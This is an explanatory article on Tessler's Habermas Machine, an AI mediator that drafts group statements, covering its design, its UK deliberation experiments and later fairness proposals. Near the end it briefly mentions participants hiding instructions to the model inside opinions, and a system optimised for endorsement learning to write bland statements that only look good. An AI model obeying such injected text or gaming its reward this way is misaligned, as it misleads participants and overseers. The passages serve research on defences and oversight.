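# Michael Henry Tessler on AI-mediated deliberation and the Habermas Machine

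## Tessler's work and how the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find a position they can share. Members of a small group write their opinions on a public question, and the system turns them into a group statement, a short text on behalf of the whole group, which the members then rate, rank and criticise. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Michael Henry (MH) Tessler and Michiel Bakker share first authorship. Their co-authors are Daniel Jarrett, Hannah Sheahan, Martin Chadwick, Raphael Koster, Georgina Evans, Lucy Campbell-Gillingham, Tantum Collins, David Parkes, Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield. The project draws on deliberative democracy, the view that collective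 decisions are legitimate when they come from public reasoning among free and equal citizens.

Tessler came to AI from the psychology of language. He studied mathematics at the University of Virginia and then cognitive neuroscience at the US National Institutes of Health, according to *The Peacemaking Machine*, the Burnes Center for Social Change's notice for a talk he gave with Bakker. He then earned a doctorate in psychology at Stanford under Noah Goodman and took a postdoctoral post at MIT, where, according to his homepage, he worked with Josh Tenenbaum and Roger Levy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *MH Tessler* lists him as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, working on the safety and alignment of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

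Much of his earlier research concerned a puzzle about ordinary sentences. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" does not, although about half of all robins fit each description. In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2016) proposed that such a sentence literally means only that the share of the category with the property exceeds some unspecified threshold. Listeners infer the threshold from what they already believe about other categories. Some kinds of animal, including nearly all mammals, lay no eggs, so a listener learns something about robins from the first sentence. Most kinds are about half female, so the second sentence would mislead. Their model predicted how readily people endorse a sentence given their background beliefs, and the Habermas Machine depends on the same general kind of prediction, made by a neural network. A later paper with Goodman,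 *Warm (for Winter)*, which Neurotree's *Michael Henry Tessler* lists under 2022, dealt with how listeners infer the comparison that a word like "warm" leaves unspoken.

### The problem and the name

A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly chosen citizens, representative of the population, that discusses a public issue and makes recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have used large ones for national policy. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues started from the format's known weaknesses. Assemblies take a good deal of time and money from organisers and participants, and deliberation works only in groups of limited size. Participants may also hear some voices more than others, and some speakers may take extreme positions to gain influence. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that public consultation produced a better American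 system for allocating donor kidneys, but that the process took 20 years.

The solution they tested borrows caucus mediation from professional mediators. Each participant talks privately with the mediator, and not with the other participants. The mediator then proposes something they might all accept. A human mediator can do this for a handful of people, but a language model has an obvious advantage when there are hundreds of opinions to read and reconcile.

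The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Political theorists have since asked whether a machine that keeps people apart fits that theory. The study's stated aim is to find common ground, which is more modest than full agreement. Common ground here means what the members of a group accept as a shared basis for proceeding, whether or not each holds it as a personal conviction. A member may endorse a group statement because it seems a fair record of the discussion, including the disagreements.

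### The 2022 predecessor

The design grew out of an earlier system that eleven DeepMind researchers, including Tessler, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They asked groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from those opinions. A second model, the reward model, then estimated how much each person would agree with each draft, based on that person's written opinion.

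That left the problem of turning five predicted scores into one choice. Bakker and colleagues used a social welfare function, a formula from economics that converts individual utilities into a single figure for the group. Theirs came from a family with one adjustable parameter, α, which sets how much weight the worst-off members receive:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\qquad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1)$$

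Here *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of person *i*. When α is zero, the formula gives the plain average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the score of the member who agrees least matters. This end of the scale is Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that make the worst-off person as well off as possible. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the function becomes the geometric mean of the scores.

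Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. They preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion written by a fellow group member 65% of the time. To check whether the statements reflected the group's opinions or were merely agreeable prose, Bakker and colleagues silently left one or two people's opinions out of some drafts. Those people agreed with the resulting statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality almost the same.

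The choice of welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* directly compares utilitarian, Rawlsian and intermediate versions in its appendix, and none scored best by its own standard, possibly because the utilitarian version already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters and left the other versions little to add.

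By the time of the *Science* study, the team had replaced welfare functions with rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give two reasons. Averaging scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, which is questionable, and it may reward people who overstate their case. In an invented example that shows both problems, four members of a group would score statement P at 5 and statement Q at 4, and the fifth would score P at 3 and Q at 5. P wins on average, by 4.6 to 4.2. If the fifth member comes across as much more vehement, with 1 for P and 7 for Q, the averages become 4.2 and 4.6, and Q wins although four of the five still prefer P. A ranking records only that the fifth member puts Q first, so the extra vehemence has no effect. However, a ranking also ignores strong feeling when it is sincere.

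### One round of deliberation

In the *Science* study, groups of up to five people typically worked through three questions in about an hour. Each round covered one question, took roughly 15 minutes, and ran as follows.

1. Each participant reads a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and has five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions run from 10 to 200 words, with an average of 65, and usually contain a position and some reasons for it.
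2. The Habermas Machine receives all the opinions and returns several candidate group statements.
3. Participants rate how far they endorse each statement and how good its argument is, whatever their own view. They also rank the statements by how much they agree with them. A voting rule combines the rankings and picks a winner.
4. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement.
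5. The machine takes in the critiques, along with the original opinions and the first winner, and produces a set of revised statements.
6. Participants rate and rank the revised statements, and the same voting rule picks a second winner.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one, and fill in a short survey on whether their views have changed.

Participants knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements. They rated their own position on each question before the first round and after the last, which let the researchers measure changes in opinion.

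The critique stage is the main addition to the 2022 procedure, in which people rated statements but could not comment on them. It gives a dissatisfied minority another chance to influence the group statement, because members who find the first winning statement one-sided can say so, and the next set of drafts can reflect their criticism.

### Inside the machine

The Habermas Machine generates many drafts of a group statement, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and counts the predicted rankings as ballots. Participants don't see this simulated election, only the statements that win it. The system uses two language models, both of which the team made by further training Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022.

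The generative model has 70 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It writes 16 candidate statements based on the question and everyone's opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained it on group statements that participants in earlier sessions had rated as high quality. The training data covered 578 groups, with 2,473 people and 1,630 questions.

The personalised reward model is far smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. It takes one person's opinion (and, in the second half of a round, that person's critique) and one candidate statement, and returns a number estimating how much the person would agree with the statement. Repeating this for five people and 16 candidates gives 80 numbers, which the machine converts into five ranked ballots. The model still did better than a much larger general-purpose model that had received instructions but no special training.

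The reward model learned from the rankings that real participants had given. A ranking of four statements contains six pairwise preferences (first over second, first over third, and so on), and the team fitted these with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores. If *r*(*s*) is the score of statement *s* for a given person on a given question, the probability that this person prefers statement *s*₁ to statement *s*₂ is

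$$P(s_1 \succ s_2)=\frac{e^{\,r(s_1)}}{e^{\,r(s_1)}+e^{\,r(s_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s_1)-r(s_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score for one person would leave all of that person's probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons don't establish a common zero for different people's scores. A Rawlsian rule needs one because it has to identify whose score is lowest. The 2022 reward model also learned from pairwise preferences, and Bakker and colleagues said that, for simplicity, they assumed scores were comparable between people. Converting the scores to rankings makes this assumption unnecessary.

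Participants ranked statements by how much they agreed with them, so the reward model predicts personal agreement. The study's definition of common ground also includes statements that people accept as fair while disagreeing with them, but the model has no separate way to identify these.

### Counting the ballots

The Habermas Machine combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks a winner from ranked ballots by comparing the candidates in pairs. The participants' own rankings go through the same rule. The method is also widely used outside AI. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018, since updated) reports that more than 200 organisations use it, including the Debian software project, and lists the Habermas Machine among its applications.

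An invented example shows how the rule can favour a compromise. Five people discuss the voting age. Statement A proposes lowering it to 16 at once, statement B proposes a trial in local elections, and statement C proposes leaving it at 18. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
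| A against B | 2 | 3 | B |
| B against C | 3 | 2 | B |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | A |

B beats each rival by three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first. A count of first choices would place B last, behind A and C with two votes each. An instant-runoff election would eliminate B first, transfer the fifth person's vote, and elect A. The Schulze method elects B. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that a candidate who beats every rival head to head is always the sole Schulze winner.

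Often no such candidate exists, because majority preferences can form a cycle. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, in which *d* beats *a* and *b* but loses to *c* by 12 votes to 9, while *c* loses to *a*. The Schulze method settles such cases by also counting indirect victories. Candidate *d* beats *b* with 19 votes, *b* beats *a* with 13, and *a* beats *c* with 14. These wins form a chain from *d* to *c*, which is as strong as its weakest win, 13 votes. The strongest chain from *c* to *d* is *c*'s direct win, with 12 votes. Since 13 exceeds 12, *d* finishes ahead of *c*, and the same calculation puts *d* ahead of *a* and *b*.

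The designers also chose this rule because it keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. Sixteen drafts written by one model from the same five opinions are likely to include some that say nearly the same thing. Suppose (again an invented case) that three members of a group favour a compromise and two favour a rival statement, but the compromise appears in three slightly different wordings and each of its supporters likes a different one best. If only first choices counted, each wording would get one vote and the rival would win with two. In pairwise comparisons, every wording beats the rival by three to two. The rival beats none of them, so no chain of victories can lead from it back to a wording. One of the three wordings therefore wins, and the choice among them matters little because they say nearly the same thing.

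Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. Strictly, clones are candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate between them. Two paraphrases of a statement will usually come close to this but may not meet it exactly, because a small change of wording may shift one person's predicted ranking enough for a third statement to come between them. The formal guarantee then no longer applies, though each paraphrase still keeps any pairwise majorities it has.

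## What the experiments with British participants found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine between January and August 2023 on adults living in the United Kingdom. The study had 5,734 participants, including those whose sessions supplied training data. Roughly half took part in the seven experiments that evaluated the system. The researchers preregistered all seven, publicly recording the sample sizes, data exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most favourable analysis afterwards. However, some of the more striking findings come from exploratory analyses, which deserve less confidence.

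The system is also old by current standards. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe its reward model as "relatively small and dated". *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a far newer model, in which 1,173 Americans discussed policy in live text chat. The results below show what a 2022 language model could do with special training.

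Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so the sample consisted of whoever was available and willing. It represented the population reasonably well, except that it included too few people over 65. Reweighting the data to correct for such imbalances gave similar results. Chinchilla generated 10,000 discussion questions from 175 examples that the researchers had written, and the team kept about 5,500 after removing those that were unclear, unsafe or likely to provoke offensive comments. The remaining questions still covered contentious subjects such as Brexit and asylum, but in a form chosen to keep the discussion civil.

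### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each one that the group preferred. The bonuses could raise their base pay by up to about half. In each of four rounds, the other members wrote their opinions and then judged two statements, one from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. There was no critique stage.

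Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, with about 36% greater odds of a higher rating, and thought them better argued, with about 54% greater odds of a higher quality rating. These differences are statistically clear, but the machine's lead in preference was modest given that the mediators were lay people with a few minutes to write.

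Length may explain part of the gap. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had refined their methods over several pilot tests to get mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings, the endorsement ratings and the quality ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, but the article reports this result only for endorsement. The 56% figure comes from the rankings, so some of the machine's lead there may be due to its longer statements.

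A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less like the personal opinion of whoever wrote them. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The article's abstract nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which fits the finding about personal opinion but not the one about fair summaries.

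The experiment covers only a small part of what mediators do. A professional would normally ask questions, notice what people leave out and return with a second proposal. These mediators wrote a single paragraph from a handful of written opinions. The machine had also trained on exactly this task. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues emphasize the machine's speed more than its win, since it took seconds to do what took the mediators several minutes.

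It is also uncertain what the ratings measure. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* that participants' belief in the machine's objectivity may have affected how they judged the process, according to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, *Letter in Science (2025)*. None of the seven experiments set out to vary what participants believed about who or what wrote a statement, so the study cannot show whether this belief affected their judgments.

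### Whether critiques improve the statement

The three main experiments used the full procedure, including critiques. 1,692 people in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds. In the final choice, participants preferred the revised statement to the statement that had won initially 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. Some questions came from 12 topics that the team had kept out of the training data to check that the machine could handle unfamiliar debates.

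These experiments also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election among the drafts contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. Choosing well among drafts apparently mattered more than training the model that wrote them.

However, people might prefer a revised statement for reasons unrelated to its content. They might favor it because it is the last one they read, or because they have just spent several minutes writing a critique. People value a result more when they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification.

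The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before. The machine then produced some statements with access to the critiques and some without, and participants rated and ranked both kinds together. They saw both at the same point in the session and after the same effort, so neither recency nor effort could favour one kind. The groups still ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, and the difference remained after controlling for length.

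This is probably the cleanest result in the study. It shows that the content of the critiques improves the statements in the eyes of the participants who wrote those critiques. Effort and recency may still have contributed to the 64 to 68% figures, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The result also doesn't show why participants liked the revisions. They may have found them fairer, or they may simply have enjoyed seeing their own objections in the text.

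### Group agreement before and after

A group can endorse a statement without anyone's opinion moving. To find out whether opinions did move, the researchers compared how far participants agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the session. From the answers they calculated group agreement, the gap in percentage points between those who agree and those who disagree. If *a* members of a group of *n* agree to any extent and *d* disagree to any extent, then

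$$G=100\times\frac{|a-d|}{n}$$

When four of five people agree and one disagrees, group agreement is 80% minus 20%, or 60 points. A three-to-two split gives 20 points and unanimity gives 100. Neutral members count toward the group's size but not toward either side, so a group with two people on each side and one neutral scores zero.

In the three main cohorts, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. This is a small change, because when one person in a group split three to two joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would be enough to raise the average by eight. The share of unanimous groups grew more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar increases in the other two. A group counted as unanimous if all its members ended up on the same side of neutral, even if one agreed strongly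 and another only somewhat.

Participants' own accounts suggest a similarly modest shift in opinion. They reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many must have felt that the group statement expressed a view they already held. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also report that, in surveys, participants said they usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint.

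The researchers also tested whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring a group together without mediation. They had 372 people in 75 groups write opinions and then rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement did not change (the estimate was a fall of half a point), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

So exposure to other views alone does not explain the convergence. The experiment is a weaker test of mediation against conversation, though, because the unmediated participants only read and rated short texts and could not reply, ask questions or concede points. They also skipped the critique stage, so the mediated groups had both a group statement and an extra round of writing and revision, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

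Opinions converged to a similar degree whether groups preferred the human mediator's statement or the machine's. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest that the convergence may therefore come from the private, one-to-one format of caucus mediation rather than from anything special about an AI mediator. This analysis was exploratory, and its obvious weakness is that participants who preferred the human statement had also read the machine's. Those groups may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, this is the study's best evidence about what caused the convergence, and it favours the procedure over the machine.

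The researchers also found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the starting positions of the others in their group. They take this as a sign that a good statement lets people shift their positions. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already moving towards the group's view would find its statement easier to endorse.

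### Minority opinions and the pull of the majority

A machine designed to win endorsement could do well with statements that please four people and leave out the fifth person's opinion. To check for this, the researchers measured how much each person's opinion contributed to a statement. They used text embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of 768 numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

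For each question, they embedded one sentence that clearly agreed with the position and one that clearly disagreed. The line between these two points serves as a scale, and any opinion or group statement gets a score according to where it falls along that line. If **x** is the embedding of a text, **y** that of the agreeing sentence and **n** that of the disagreeing one, the score can take the form

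$$p(\mathbf{x})=\frac{(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{n})\cdot(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{n})}{\lVert\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{n}\rVert^{2}}$$

which is 0 at the disagreeing sentence and 1 at the agreeing one. The researchers then treated the score of each group statement as a weighted average of its members' scores, with weights that add up to one, and estimated the weights from the data. Adding up the weights of the members on the smaller side gives the minority weight.

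Suppose four members of a group score 0.8 and the fifth scores 0.2. If everyone counts equally, the minority weight is 0.2, the minority's share of the group, and the statement should score 0.68. A statement that scores 0.62 would imply a minority weight of 0.3, more than the dissenter's share.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first group statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. According to the researchers, this happened because the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. Groups generally preferred the revised statements, so the statements kept their majority support despite the extra weight given to minority views.

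The measure is rough, since scores for individual opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants reported, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A statement can also score near the middle of the scale whether it balances two sets of reasons or avoids them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new framings that go beyond any mixture of the original opinions.

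The procedure gave dissenters more than their share of the text of the group statements, but opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. About 77% of rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%, depending on the cohort. Chance alone would not produce this pattern, because random switching would tend to enlarge minorities. In a group split four to one, four people could switch to the minority and only one could switch to the majority.

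Groups may have moved towards the majority because participants read too many statements that favoured it. The researchers found no reliable relationship between the share of a group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion and how far the group moved towards the majority. This makes the explanation less likely, but the check relies on the same rough scale and would miss a slant in tone or in the choice of arguments.

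### The virtual citizens' assembly

The last experiment used a sample closer to that of a real citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and used the same procedure as the main cohorts. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and group agreement rose significantly again.

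Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could now see whether groups with no contact between them moved in the same direction. In the earlier experiments, two groups would both count as less divided even if one converged on raising a tax and the other on cutting it. The researchers found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Strength of evidence |
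|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (*P* < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (*P* < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (*P* < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (*P* < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal (*P* < 0.05) |

The *P* values are based on changes in the full ratings, not on the percentages. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. According to the Burnes Center for Social Change, Tessler said at a talk in 2025 that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

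The asylum result stands out because a minority position became a narrow majority. This result and the prison result would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing nine questions, but the other three might not. The analysis was exploratory, and nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

If every group's opinions shift in the same direction, the machine may be biased in that direction. The researchers tested for this much as they had tested for a majority slant. They measured how often each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its members' median opinion, and checked whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further towards agreement. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant (*P* = 0.15). In the article's opening summary, the researchers conclude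 that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a stronger claim than a non-significant result can support. Because the test compares groups with one another, it also would not detect a slant that affected all of them equally.

The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same nine questions without the machine. Some of the change in participants' views could have come from spending an hour thinking and writing about prisons or asylum. Agreement did not rise in the groups that only rated each other's opinions, which is indirect evidence against this explanation, but those groups were made up of different people answering different questions.

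The event left out an important part of a full citizens' assembly, in which members usually hear from experts and examine evidence before they deliberate. The machine does not check facts, so an error shared by several members could pass into the group statement. The 51% who favoured easier entry for asylum seekers had read group statements based on their fellow members' opinions, but no briefing on the asylum system.

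### Stakes and timing

Participants in these experiments were paid for their time, and nothing they wrote changed a law, budget or institution. People with something to lose might argue harder, refuse to endorse a compromise or misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. The groups also had at most five members. The researchers tested the machine only in Britain, though they see no reason why the results should hold only there.

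Participants gave their second set of ratings immediately after the last round. The study reports no follow-up, so it is unknown whether someone who moved towards the group still held the new view a week later. The virtual assembly met three weeks in a row, but participants considered three new questions each week, so it did not test this either.

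## Tessler's proposals for larger, fairer and better-informed deliberation

At a Columbia University workshop in April 2025, Tessler and Georgina Evans, with nine co-authors, presented an essay on what systems like the Habermas Machine could do for democracy. The essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, came out as a preprint in January 2026. It starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, the claim that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote lets everybody take part and counts each ballot equally, but voters don't have to think the question through. An online forum can host serious discussion among many people, but organised groups and people with time to spare may dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens is briefed on an issue, discusses it and is then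 polled again. Participants have an equal say and deliberate, but the process is hard to run for more than a few hundred people.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that AI mediation could ease this trade-off, and they propose ways to pursue each of the three goals. Their essay reports no new experiments, but other researchers have since tested several of the proposals or similar ideas. Bakker, who co-wrote the essay, worked with them in two cases.

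### Equality: the vote count and the drafts

The machine's simulated election can be unfair because of the drafts the machine writes, the rankings it predicts for each person, or the rule that counts those rankings. The rule is the easiest to change because it is an explicit formula that anyone can inspect. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that designers could replace it with one that gives minorities more influence.

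Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think they should. Under the Schulze method, a statement that three of five members rank first will win even if the other two rank it last. The British experiments found that minorities had a fair influence on average, but an average guarantees nothing to any particular group. Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the 1980s. In a group of *n* members with *m* drafts to choose from, a coalition *T* can block a draft if there is a set *S* of other drafts that everyone in the coalition prefers to it, and

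$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

The core consists of the drafts that no coalition can block, and it always contains at least one. With five members and 16 drafts, a single member can block a draft if they prefer at least 13 others to it, so each member can rule out their bottom three. Two members can jointly block a draft if they both prefer at least ten others to it. A draft that three members rank first and two rank last would be outside the core, since either of those two could block it alone.

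This approach also lets near-identical drafts affect the result, which the Schulze method was chosen partly to prevent. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it however many neutral drafts there are. Under the veto standard, the minority can block it because it prefers nearly every alternative. The drawback is that the power to block depends on what the language model tends to write. If most drafts lean one way, dissenters have fewer alternatives that they prefer.

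Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on 100 simulated voters at a time, with GPT-5 mini playing each voter. They measured how far the blocking threshold would have to rise before no coalition could block the winning statement. On abortion, the most difficult of their six topics for the Schulze method, the average rise was 1.1 percentage points for Schulze, 0.1 for a veto-based rule and 8.7 for a simple count of first choices. The Schulze method did fairly well on average, and the main argument for a veto is that it protects against rare bad outcomes.

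The drafts may be a bigger problem. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the original system did nothing to ensure variety among them except exclude exact duplicates. They would like each set of drafts to reflect the spread of opinion in the group, while individual drafts try different framings and compromises. The simulations give some reason for concern. When a GPT model wrote a common-ground statement on abortion from 20 of the simulated voters' own statements, the result was about half a point short of safe for a mixed population, but 23 points short for an all-conservative one. The all-conservative shortfall fell to 11 points when the model received descriptions of 20 of the voters instead of their statements.

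### Writing for the least satisfied member

Voting can only choose among existing drafts, so the model that writes them has some control over the agenda. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to build fairness into the writing itself. They prompt a language model with one member's opinion, record the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and repeat this for every member. Beam search then builds the statement word by word. At each step, it scores each partial statement by how well it suits the member it suits least, and keeps the four with the highest scores.

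They score a finished statement by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If *p*ᵢ(*a*ₜ) is the probability of the statement's *t*-th word according to the model prompted with member *i*'s opinion, and the statement has *L* words, the score of the worst-off member is

$$\max_i\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_i(a_t)\right)$$

A score of 1 would mean the model predicted every word with certainty, and higher scores mean a worse fit. Blair and Larson took three questions and the participants' opinions from the Habermas Machine's published data.

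| Method | Worst-off member's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Search a few words ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with a prompted Llama model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the search methods because they directly optimise the quantity in the table. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also wrote most of the statements and scored all of them. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson say this may explain why those statements scored poorly.

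In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each member, and Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank each method received. Beam search averaged 5.07 and a prompted Habermas Machine 5.40, so the gap nearly closed. The best result, 3.33, came from writing 50 complete statements and keeping the one that best suited its least satisfied member. Selecting for the least satisfied member therefore seems to help, but the word-by-word search may be unnecessary. No people rated these statements, and when Blair and Larson compared a similar score with people's ratings of statements on abortion, the correlation was somewhat low. In the 2022 study, where people did the rating, an egalitarian rule made no reliable difference.

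### Letting people correct the machine

The ballots in the simulated election are predictions, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that fairness requires these predictions to be equally accurate for everyone. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The essay suggests more varied training data, clarifying questions when the system is unsure about someone, and vote counting that accounts for this uncertainty instead of using a single best guess. It also proposes showing people their predicted rankings of the statements so that they can correct them during the session.

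In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) extends the idea from predictions to the text. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round. To find out whose opinion led to a clause, the system would delete a contribution, regenerate the text and compare the two versions. Zaghouani has not tested this proposal.

Early evidence suggests that few people would use such controls. Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents take part in deliberations for absent users, who can edit anything their agent has written. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. People might correct the Habermas Machine more often, because correcting a prediction during a session would take less effort than returning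 to a website after a weekly email, but the option would protect only those who used it.

The Habermas Machine assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave strategic misreporting as an open problem. Participants who are allowed to correct a prediction could also falsify it. Because scores are turned into rankings, people gain nothing from vehemence alone, but the machine still infers each ranking from what the person writes. Someone who would accept a trial of votes at 16 in local elections could claim to oppose any change, hoping to pull the group statement towards the status quo. The system is too complex for anyone to predict reliably whether this would work, though frequent users might learn which tactics do. The essay calls for deliberate attempts to break the system, methods of detecting insincere opinions and rules that reward honesty.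 Participants could also attack the system more crudely by hiding instructions to the model inside an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes training a model to resist hidden instructions that reverse a consensus statement.

### Participation: a statement from 1,000 opinions

The experiments used groups of at most five people. A human mediator can still compete at that size, but nobody could do the same job for 1,000 people. The main technical limit for a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and the largest windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

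Checking the result is much harder. At the experiments' average of 65 words per opinion, 1,000 opinions come to 65,000 words, or more than four hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The reader would also have to judge whether a single paragraph fairly represented them all and whether the model had invented any. A system that optimises for endorsement might also learn to write short, bland statements that nobody objects to.

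Tessler, Evans and colleagues identify this as a case of scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of supervising a system whose work people can't easily evaluate. If overseers reward whatever looks good to them, they may train the system to produce work that only looks good. One response is to have AI help with the checking. The essay cites an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Another response is to break the task into pieces small enough for a person to check, as researchers did when they had an early language model summarise whole books section by section.

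The essay's main proposal for scale is hierarchical aggregation, which applies the second approach to deliberation. A town of 1,000 residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a group statement for each table. It would then group the tables into ten clusters of ten, write one statement per cluster, and combine those ten into a single statement. People could inspect all 111 statements, each based on only ten texts.

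A resident who wanted to trace the path from their own opinion to the final statement would read the ten opinions from their table, the ten table statements in their cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final statement. If group statements average about 126 words, as they did in the comparison with human mediators, this comes to about 3,300 words, or 13 minutes of reading.

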